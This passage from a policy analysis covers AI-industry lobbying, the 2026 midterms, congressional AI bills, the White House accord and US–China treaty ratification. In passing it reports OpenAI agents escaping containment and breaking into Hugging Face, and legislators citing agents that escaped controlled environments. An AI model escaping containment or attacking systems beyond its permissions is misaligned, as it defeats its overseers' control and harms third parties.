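Leading the Future set out to copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that all 74 Fairshake candidates who were clear or likely favourites won, compared with 10 of 18 in competitive races. The AI networks mostly avoided competitive general elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to those elections.

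A safe seat can still have a close primary, and outside money may decide it, as Fox News noted when Leading the Future entered several Republican contests. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries. But Kovacevich says AI groups usually back incumbents, who usually win. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing similar primaries with and without it.

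Most of the Republicans that either AI network supported in the few competitive races lost. In South Carolina, American Mission, which is Leading the Future's Republican arm, and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

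Those defeats, like the victories, are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that the slogan "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). If she is right, then after a halt the companies' best argument against halting alone could work better on senators than on voters. But voters heard the slogan while American companies were still training models, and it might persuade more of them if those companies had stopped and Chinese ones had not.

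Helping a candidate win a seat also does not guarantee that candidate's vote. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Still, a group needs much less loyalty from legislators to block a bill than to pass one. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate"; a treaty would need 67.

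### What the companies asked for

When it announced its second donation, Anthropic (2026) said it wants governments to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and have a way to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Blocking deployment, the release of a model for use, is narrower than banning training. The company also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, so that democracies keep their lead. These controls could get in the way of a treaty. If Washington offered China more chips in return for accepting a ceiling on training, Anthropic would have to choose between the ceiling and the export controls.

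Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation among the world's governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That is consistent with being willing to slow down if its competitors do too, but it is also the least demanding of the three steps. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

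OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days earlier, and critics saw Brockman's donation as contradicting that position. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know where public opinion is. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity.

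The two positions are more compatible than the critics suggested. Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework, and a federal law could override tougher state laws while being mandatory, fairly mild and stricter on paper than in practice. A company's support for national rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a ceiling on training.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Nvidia and five AI developers signed the voluntary White House Accord, but it covers internal controls and auditors, so a chip maker can sign it without selling fewer chips.

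### Whether a pause changed what companies wanted

DeSombre's argument about regulated industries suggests that a restrained company will want its competitors restrained in the same way. Several AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026, so comparing their lobbying before and after gives a rough test of this.

| Company | Its own restraint | Its position on common rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
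| Anthropic | Said on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Funded Public First Action from February and asked for power to block dangerous models in July |
| OpenAI | Said on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks | Called for mandatory national rules on 9 September |
| Meta | Said by mid-September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown |

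Only OpenAI's timing fits the argument that pausing leads a company to call for rules. Anthropic asked for binding rules before its pause, so the pause cannot have been the reason. Meta held back a model but did not ask for others to be slowed. OpenAI's case is also doubtful, because in July a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which could easily have caused both its pause and its call for rules.

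There are other explanations for OpenAI's call. A company whose agents have attacked another company has reason to fear lawsuits and investigations, and a federal standard would let it argue that it had done what the law required. Public opinion also leaned toward federal rules. In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent wanted them to continue.

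OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that Reuters expects to be among the largest ever. Investors might prefer one predictable federal law to many state ones, but they would not welcome a law that delayed new products. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce profits by causing such delays. The share sales therefore help explain why a company would ask for a uniform law, and they give it a reason not to ask for a strict one.

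A more cynical explanation is that rules would hurt smaller rivals. Testing, outside evaluation and strong security cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large one can spread the expense over far more customers. This fits OpenAI's request better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic proposes these duties for frontier developers, few of which are small.

The pauses of 2026 are a weak test because they covered part of each company's work, lasted weeks, and could end whenever executives chose. DuPont began to favour worldwide limits on CFCs when it expected American rules that it could not lift by itself. No AI company has yet been in that position.

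### Which companies would lobby for ratification

The following claims are inferences from how each kind of company makes money. As in the earlier calculation, *v* is the value of a treaty to a company, on a scale where no rule is worth 1 and a lone rule is worth 0.

| Kind of company | What a lone halt would cost it | What a treaty would change | Likely lobbying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | New models and their lead | Chinese rivals stop too | Repeal at first, then a treaty if the halt looks durable |
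| Chip makers | American orders for training chips | Foreign orders fall as well | Repeal, and against the treaty |
| Cloud companies | Customers who rent computers for training | Training cannot move to their foreign data centres | Repeal, with little interest in a treaty |
| Open-weight developers | Depends on the ceiling | Chinese rivals stop, but publishing may become harder | Divided |
| Investors | Growth in the companies they own | Slow growth looks permanent | Mostly repeal |

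Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are the only group with a strong reason to want a treaty, because a unilateral halt lets Chinese competitors catch up and a treaty would hold those competitors back too. Anthropic seems the most likely to support ratification early, because it already accepts that governments should be able to block a dangerous model. OpenAI would probably wait until repealing the halt looked hopeless.

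Chip makers are in nearly the opposite position. Nvidia would lose some domestic orders under a halt that covered only American training runs, but it could still sell to developers elsewhere if exports remained legal. A treaty like MIRI's would cut off much of that business too, and would put its customers' larger clusters under monitoring. Such a company might prefer the lone halt to Senate approval of the treaty, which would make *v* negative, say −0.2. The treaty campaign would then have negative value to the company however durable the halt was.

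The chip makers could change their minds if the treaty reopened the Chinese market for chips that run existing models, which might raise their *v* well above zero. But Anthropic wants to restrict such sales, and security hawks in the Senate would probably object as well. A president who added this clause to win over the chip makers could lose the support of Anthropic, the developer most willing to help him.

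Much of the cloud companies' business is renting out computers to run existing models, which would continue under either a halt or a treaty. A unilateral halt might even move some training to their data centres abroad, unless the law also covered American companies' operations overseas. But their interests are mixed, because Google also builds frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in frontier developers. These companies might leave the most vocal lobbying to others and focus on the details of inspection.

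The level of the law's ceiling on training runs would matter most to open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download. If it stopped only the very largest runs, smaller developers could keep working up towards the limit while the leaders stood still, and some might quietly welcome it. A ceiling as low as the one in MIRI's draft would stop many of the smaller developers too. A treaty would restrain their Chinese competitors, but negotiators might well restrict publication, because inspectors could not monitor a model once thousands of people had copied it.

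Investors with stakes across the AI industry would have the most to lose from a treaty, since it would make a temporary halt look permanent. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in OpenAI and also backs Leading the Future. An investor with money only in the company with the best model might feel differently. The planned share sales could also increase opposition, because pension funds and ordinary savers would then own part of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many more people would immediately lose money in a later halt.

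These interests do not match the two camps of 2026. Leading the Future brought together OpenAI's president and investors with broad portfolios, who agreed about state laws. If a halt seemed likely to last, OpenAI might come to want a treaty that many of those investors would fight. Public First's donors could also divide, because some gave money to protect the American lead over China and others to slow AI down. Donors who mainly wanted American companies to slow down would already have that, and might not give again to help a treaty through the Senate.

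## Congress, the White House and security hawks on AI limits

Members of Congress are divided, much as the donors are, over whether American companies should stop if Chinese companies don't. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want them to stop. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest thing now before Congress to an early domestic halt. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

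### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. The threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so it would not affect most universities and small companies.

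The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limited the term to systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

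The bill also bans certain "precursor" abilities. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, adds the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

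People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, would force a company to dissolve. These penalties would add to the motives for backlash that Patashnik described, because executives would worry about prison as well as share prices.

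The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so the president would have more influence over it than a statute usually allows. A president who wanted companies to resume training could fill the posts quickly and approve mild rules, or appoint a secretary who would raise the threshold. A president who favored the pause could leave posts empty. The Senate would also have influence, because it confirms cabinet secretaries. A senator voting on a treaty would therefore judge the halt's chance of surviving largely by who was president.

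Under the bill, halted companies could also ask for early rules that let them start again, which is easier than asking for repeal or a treaty. Suppose that, on the scale used for companies earlier, resuming under moderate rules is worth 0.8 and lobbying has an even chance of achieving it, for an expected value of 0.4. A company would then do better campaigning for a treaty worth 0.5 to it only if the treaty were more than 80 per cent likely. These numbers are invented, but DeSombre's alliance between environmentalists and industry formed when companies could not escape a rule, and this bill would offer them a way out.

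### What the bill says about other countries

Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists coordination with allies and export controls. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared these agreements to those of the Cold War. Sanders urged President Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. If the sponsors mean this, they belong with the safety senators in the invented Senate, who would still want a treaty after winning a halt.

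But neither Roll Call nor the sponsors' summary describes a reciprocity clause. The pause would run until the department was ready and then end, whether or not China had signed anything. The agreements would concern the permanent ban. China would therefore have little reason to hurry, and if the pause ended before a treaty vote, senators who rejected the treaty would be choosing a race under federal licensing rather than a unilateral halt.

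Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own limits through voluntary commitments. This is a fair argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Earlier that month, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

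The ban's wording would also cause trouble in a treaty. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. Caleb Max, who heads an association that favours business-friendly AI laws, made a similar argument to reporters. He said some executives could claim their systems had already met the bill's definition, which would make it a ban on AI in practice. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the technology, praised the same definition because it targets systems able to overpower the federal government without specifying in advance how such a system would work.

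A definition like that suits a regulator who can examine the model, but two rival governments would probably quarrel over every case, each suspecting the other of calling its own systems harmless. The 10²⁵ threshold would be easier to put in a treaty because it is a number, although someone would still have to find out how much computing Chinese data centres had done. But the threshold would be a ceiling only during the pause. Once the department began approving larger models, a president could no longer argue, as the Obama administration did about mercury, that the treaty merely repeated American law.

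Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders's office pointed out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Those promises would make it awkward for the companies to call a pause unthinkable, but they could still say it was too early for one.

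### Milder limits in Congress

Congress also failed to pass far weaker measures. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a way to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would control the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

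Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the AI "kill switch" bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

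Nobody voted, so the episode shows the views of two senators but not how much support Kennedy's bill had. Paul opposed a rule that would cost the companies little and leave them in charge of it. His objection had nothing to do with China, so binding China to the same rule would not answer it, and a treaty with foreign inspectors would strengthen it.

Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he thought nothing larger could pass. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the reporters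 there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and still wanted to move forward.

Some Republicans shared these concerns. In September ten House members from both parties cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments and asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act that calls for guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, though Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had gone further in an earlier bill, S. 2938. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million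 a day, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

| Proposal | What it would require | Sponsors | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause above 10²⁵ operations and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | In committee |
| S. 2938 | Government testing, with daily fines | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Not enacted |
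| AI Emergency Button Act | A shutdown switch that the company controls | Kennedy (Republican) | Blocked on 16 September |
| Cruz–Klobuchar safety bill | Still under negotiation | Cruz (Republican), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Talks at a standstill by 29 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced |

None of the proposals with sponsors from both parties calls for a halt. An accident could still change opinions within days, but senators who passed a halt in a panic would not have agreed on a lasting reason for it, and a treaty might take years to negotiate.

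### The White House

President Trump opposes both a domestic pause and international control. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. He said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. In the same speech he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Earlier that month he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

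The president uses "super intelligence" loosely. He had decided that government documents should use it instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. So it's hard to tell whether he was endorsing machines that surpass people at everything or just the AI industry. If he meant only the industry, he could still accept a treaty that bans such machines.

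His formal policy leaves a little room for oversight. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, but it includes some national security measures. In June he also signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release. The Sanders–Casar bill would directly contradict his policy by making approval compulsory, and he would almost certainly veto it.

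On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described its main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

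The accord puts no limit on training, so it gives a treaty very little to build on. It could make one harder to ratify, as the nuclear testing moratorium may have done in 1999. A senator who wanted to vote against an AI treaty could point to the accord and say that the companies were already being careful. That excuse would be weaker than it was in 1999, when the United States had actually stopped testing.

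### The June suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is the closest it has come so far to forcing restraint on a frontier developer, but it fell well short of a halt. The suspension covered access to finished models, not the training of new ones, and applied to only one company. Anthropic's competitors could carry on and perhaps gain its customers, so they had no reason to join it in asking for common rules. DeSombre's argument applies only if a rule burdens a whole national industry while foreign companies escape it.

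Anthropic's own behaviour afterwards is more useful evidence. A month later, when it made its second donation to Public First Action, it asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Having its own models suspended had evidently not turned it against such a power. But it had favoured stronger rules before June, and it wanted the power to be exercised under clear rules, which may not be true of an improvised suspension. A company that had always resisted regulation might have come to oppose the power instead. One sympathetic company's behaviour over one summer can't show whether a whole industry would choose repeal or a treaty.

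The suspension is even weaker evidence about ratification. It left Congress no law to repeal and no treaty followed, so no senator had to decide whether to bind China to a restriction that Americans were already under. At most it shows that an administration hostile to regulation will sometimes restrict particular models. Chinese leaders might consider that when judging whether Washington would enforce a treaty against its own companies.

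### Data-centre ballot measures

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on the same day voters in many communities decided measures on data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 such measures and says that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The 45 covers all the measures on data centres, so 33 out of 45, or 73 per cent, would be the success rate of restrictive measures only if all 45 were restrictive.

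Even a precise success rate would be weak evidence of national opinion, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. The places that voted were probably more hostile than those that didn't. Landes also reports that the main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which are similar to the local complaints in the August survey.

The votes could affect frontier AI more indirectly. If enough places refuse, companies will build more slowly or build abroad, and the United States will have a patchy unilateral restraint that no treaty partner has matched. Local refusals would also raise the cost of the monitored facilities that a treaty like MIRI's requires, because inspectors would need large sites in places willing to host them.

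Some politicians have tried to join the two issues. Sanders's March bill on computing power, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would ban new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Its export ban would exempt countries with comparable protections, which makes it closer to a reciprocity clause than anything reported about the September bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had both campaigned against data centres. Their alliance shows that opposition to data centres crosses party lines, but it is much less clear whether the alliance would survive a vote on allowing Chinese inspectors into those that remain.

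### Four kinds of hawk

Security hawks are officials, legislators and advocates who judge limits on AI first by their effect on the rivalry with China. They disagree about how to handle that rivalry, so some of them might vote for a treaty.

Trump's position is that the United States should win the AI race, and Vice President Vance has a related fear of depending on Chinese AI. Senators who share this view would reject a treaty while American companies were ahead and free to train. After a unilateral halt they would be the reluctant racers of the invented Senate, because the halt would be giving up the lead they cared about. In return for their votes, they would probably want working inspections before the American ceiling became permanent, a short notice period for leaving the treaty, and government facilities able to restart training quickly. They might also try to repeal the halt first,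 and with a friendly president they would have a good chance of succeeding.

Other hawks want to slow China by denying it chips. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. The bipartisan *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 April, would restrict exports of "weaponizable advanced technology" to high-risk countries.

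Export controls on chips could both help and hinder a treaty. China would have more reason to sign if it could not easily overtake a halted America. But a senator confident that the controls were holding China back would find a lone halt less alarming, so would feel less pressure to ratify and might see no need for a treaty at all. Such a senator would most likely demand that the controls stay in place after ratification, which would stop a president from offering Beijing chips in return for a ceiling.

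The position closest to that of the both-or-neither senators is that the United States should accept limits if China does. Representative Ro Khanna of California said in September that the country urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, although few people would call him a hawk. Steinhauser has similarly called for an enforceable deal. People who think this way would vote for a treaty with or without a halt, provided they trusted the inspections. Getting them to vote for the halt would be harder, as Steinhauser's refusal to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban suggests.

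Some fairly conservative senators fear the systems themselves. Kennedy argued that an AI able to improve itself could, in the worst case, escape effective human control. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and of losing human oversight. For senators like these, a Chinese accident would be nearly as bad as an American one, so they would have reason to want a treaty whatever happened to the race. Kennedy was also a lead sponsor of the 2020 law on refrigerants, a domestic limit that later became the basis for a treaty. These senators' demands would probably concern testing and shutdown more than the exact level of the ceiling.

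The table restates these positions in terms of the invented Senate. The rankings are inferences from what people with each view have said, and no senator has publicly ranked the three outcomes.

| Position | A named holder | Likely ranking, best first | What a treaty would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the race | Trump, Vance | Race, treaty, lone halt, or race, lone halt, treaty | Working inspections and a quick way to restart |
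| Deny China chips | Banks, Warren | Varies; export controls make a lone halt less frightening | Export controls that outlast ratification |
| Limits only if China is bound | Khanna | Treaty, race, lone halt | Inspections they believe |
| Fear the systems | Hawley, Kennedy | Treaty, then uncertain | Tests and shutdown rules that also bind China |

Opponents of regulation are a separate group from the hawks, and a president who treated them as hawks would offer them the wrong things. Paul objected to the kill switch as a government mandate. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, accepts that advanced AI could threaten human freedom but argues against giving Washington sweeping power over it. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in the 2025 fiscal year and warns that politicians could misuse a cabinet department that decides which systems may proceed. A larger defence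 budget would not address this objection. A flat ceiling on training might partly address it, because it leaves officials less to decide than a licensing department does, but foreign inspectors and an international council would revive it.

### Counting to 67

With Vance breaking ties, Democrats need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, counting the independents who sit with them. If all 51 voted for a treaty and all 100 senators were present, they would need 16 Republicans to join them.

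| Democratic seats | Republicans needed to end debate on a bill (60) | Republicans needed for a treaty (67) | Treaty votes as a share of all Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 9 | 16 | 33% |
| 53 | 7 | 14 | 30% |
| 55 | 5 | 12 | 27% |

Earlier treaties suggest how hard that is. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported New START in 2010, 21 of 48 supported the Kigali Amendment in 2022, and four of 55 supported the test ban in 1999. An AI treaty would have to do about as well among Republicans as New START, which took a long and expensive campaign. Hawley and Kennedy are the only Republican senators mentioned here who might support it because they fear AI itself. At least ten more votes would have to come from hawks whose main worry is China. Each Democrat who voted no, because they disliked the treaty or thought a halt was enough, would increase the number of Republicans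 needed.

Passing the halt first would be no easier while Trump is president. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor of the House bill, wants a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors must reintroduce them. Based on the counts in the table, they would then need at least five to nine Republicans to end debate in the Senate, and they would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

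If 67 senators overrode Trump's veto, a treaty would probably have the votes too, since most of those senators would already have accepted limits that did not bind China. But they could not make Trump negotiate a treaty or submit it. American companies could then be under a halt until January 2029 with no treaty, the outcome that both-or-neither senators and reluctant racers fear most. Those senators would foresee this and be unlikely to help override the veto.

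A treaty that Trump chose to negotiate would have a much better chance of ratification. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, senators learn most from the signature of a president who dislikes restraint, and it would be hard to accuse Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, of signing because he is soft on China. Republican senators would have party reasons to follow him, and many Democrats want limits anyway. Mattes and Weeks's experiments suggest that voters would be forgiving too. Such a treaty would probably require much less than MIRI's draft does, because Trump would not have halted AI development at home and would not want to.

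A Democrat who took office in 2029 after promising a pause would face nearly the opposite situation, because hawks would trust that president's treaty less. The Los Angeles Times reported that several possible contenders, including Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, published plans to regulate AI in the weeks around the Sanders–Casar bill. A candidate who wanted a treaty more than a halt might do better to promise a pause that begins only when China's does, though that would disappoint the people who most want a pause now.

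## Approval in China and the 2026 US–China talks

A US pause that begins only when China's does would need approval in both countries. China's legislature votes on treaties, but most of the bargaining happens before a text reaches it.

### Who approves a treaty in China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months, while the full congress has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets once a year. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Foreign Ministry, often together with another ministry, sends a signed text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews it and passes it to the Standing Committee. If the committee approves the treaty by majority vote, the president ratifies it.

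The 1990 law requires this vote for peace treaties and other political treaties, agreements on borders or extradition, and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council can approve many other agreements alone, so Beijing, like Washington, has an easier route for a limited AI agreement. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, because it would be hard to reconcile with Chinese laws on state secrets.

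The Communist Party controls who sits on the committee, which very rarely rejects what the cabinet sends it. In April 1999 a fuel-tax amendment to the highway law fell one vote short in the committee, which passed a later version that autumn. The committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, had personally agreed to.

Informal approval is harder to win. *Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) found that ministries and provinces could stall one another for years over large energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam, which moved forward only after long bargaining. Xi has since gathered power in Party commissions that he chairs, including those for foreign affairs and the military. Fewer officials can now refuse him, but officials can still shape a treaty's text before he sees it, or carry it out half-heartedly afterwards.

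For an AI treaty, the most important of these groups would probably be the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The ministries that promote Chinese technology would also have a stake, as would companies such as Huawei and Alibaba and the local governments that have paid for data centres. All of them would lose something under a ceiling on training, but it is unclear how much weight Xi would give their objections.

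These groups influenced China's negotiations to enter the World Trade Organization. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington and offered large cuts in protection for Chinese industries. President Clinton turned the offer down, and American negotiators published a list of what Zhu had conceded. Ministries and industries that stood to lose attacked Zhu at home, and the two governments did not reach a deal until November.

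An American president who needed 67 senators would also be tempted to publicise every Chinese concession. Each announcement would give Chinese opponents of the treaty something to use against it.

### Whether Beijing can plead its own constraints

Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship were less credible than those from a democracy when they claimed that pressure at home ruled out a deal. Nobody outside China can count votes in the Party's leadership the way Chinese diplomats can count the senators who promise to vote no. If a Chinese negotiator said that the army would never accept inspections of military sites, American officials would suspect that Xi could order the army to accept them.

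This also has an advantage for China, since a leader who seems able to get anything approved is less likely to break a promise because of a failed vote. But American senators worry much more that Beijing would cheat deliberately.

In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argued that an autocracy can sometimes show foreign governments that it faces domestic constraints. Nationalist protests are risky for the Chinese government because the crowds may turn on it, and breaking them up makes it look unpatriotic. Allowing them therefore makes a later concession politically riskier, which foreign governments can see. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the authorities allowed large protests. In April 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they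 kept students off the streets, which signalled that they wanted a settlement.

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), give some reason to doubt that public opinion binds Beijing tightly. In their survey experiment, Chinese respondents disapproved less of backing down in a territorial dispute when their leaders justified it by, for example, appealing to China's peaceful character. A foreign government that knew this would give the protests somewhat less weight.

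AI seems a poor subject for the tactic in any case, since few people would march about a limit on training runs. Chinese resentment of American chip controls is a likelier source of pressure, and Washington had just added to it when the leaders met in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese leader who accepted a ceiling on training soon after such a measure could appear to have given in to it. Xi could cite that risk, and American officials would probably believe him more readily than if he said the Standing Committee constrained him.

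### A treaty that waits for the other side

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature and about two months after China's last announced nuclear test, but has still not ratified it. The government had submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress by 2000, and Chinese officials still say they support it. China has not formally made its ratification conditional on US ratification, but many arms control specialists expect it to ratify only after the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

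The Standing Committee almost never rejects a proposal, so it is unlikely to have held up the treaty against the leadership's wishes. More likely, the leadership sees no reason to ask for a vote and may find it convenient to leave the treaty pending there.

China loses little by waiting to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, so China's ratification alone would not bring it into force. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and China benefits from that restraint without being bound by the treaty. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

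Suppose China gains *g* if both countries ratify, loses *c* if it ratifies and the United States does not, and gets 0 if it waits. If *q* is the chance that the Senate follows, China should go first only when *q* is greater than *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*). If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, a 10 per cent chance is just enough. An American halt might raise *q*, because senators would already have accepted limits at home, but it would lower *g*, because China would already have much of what it wanted from a treaty. If *g* fell to 0.2, *q* would have to be more than a third. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any Chinese fear of China's own AI, which would raise *g* again.

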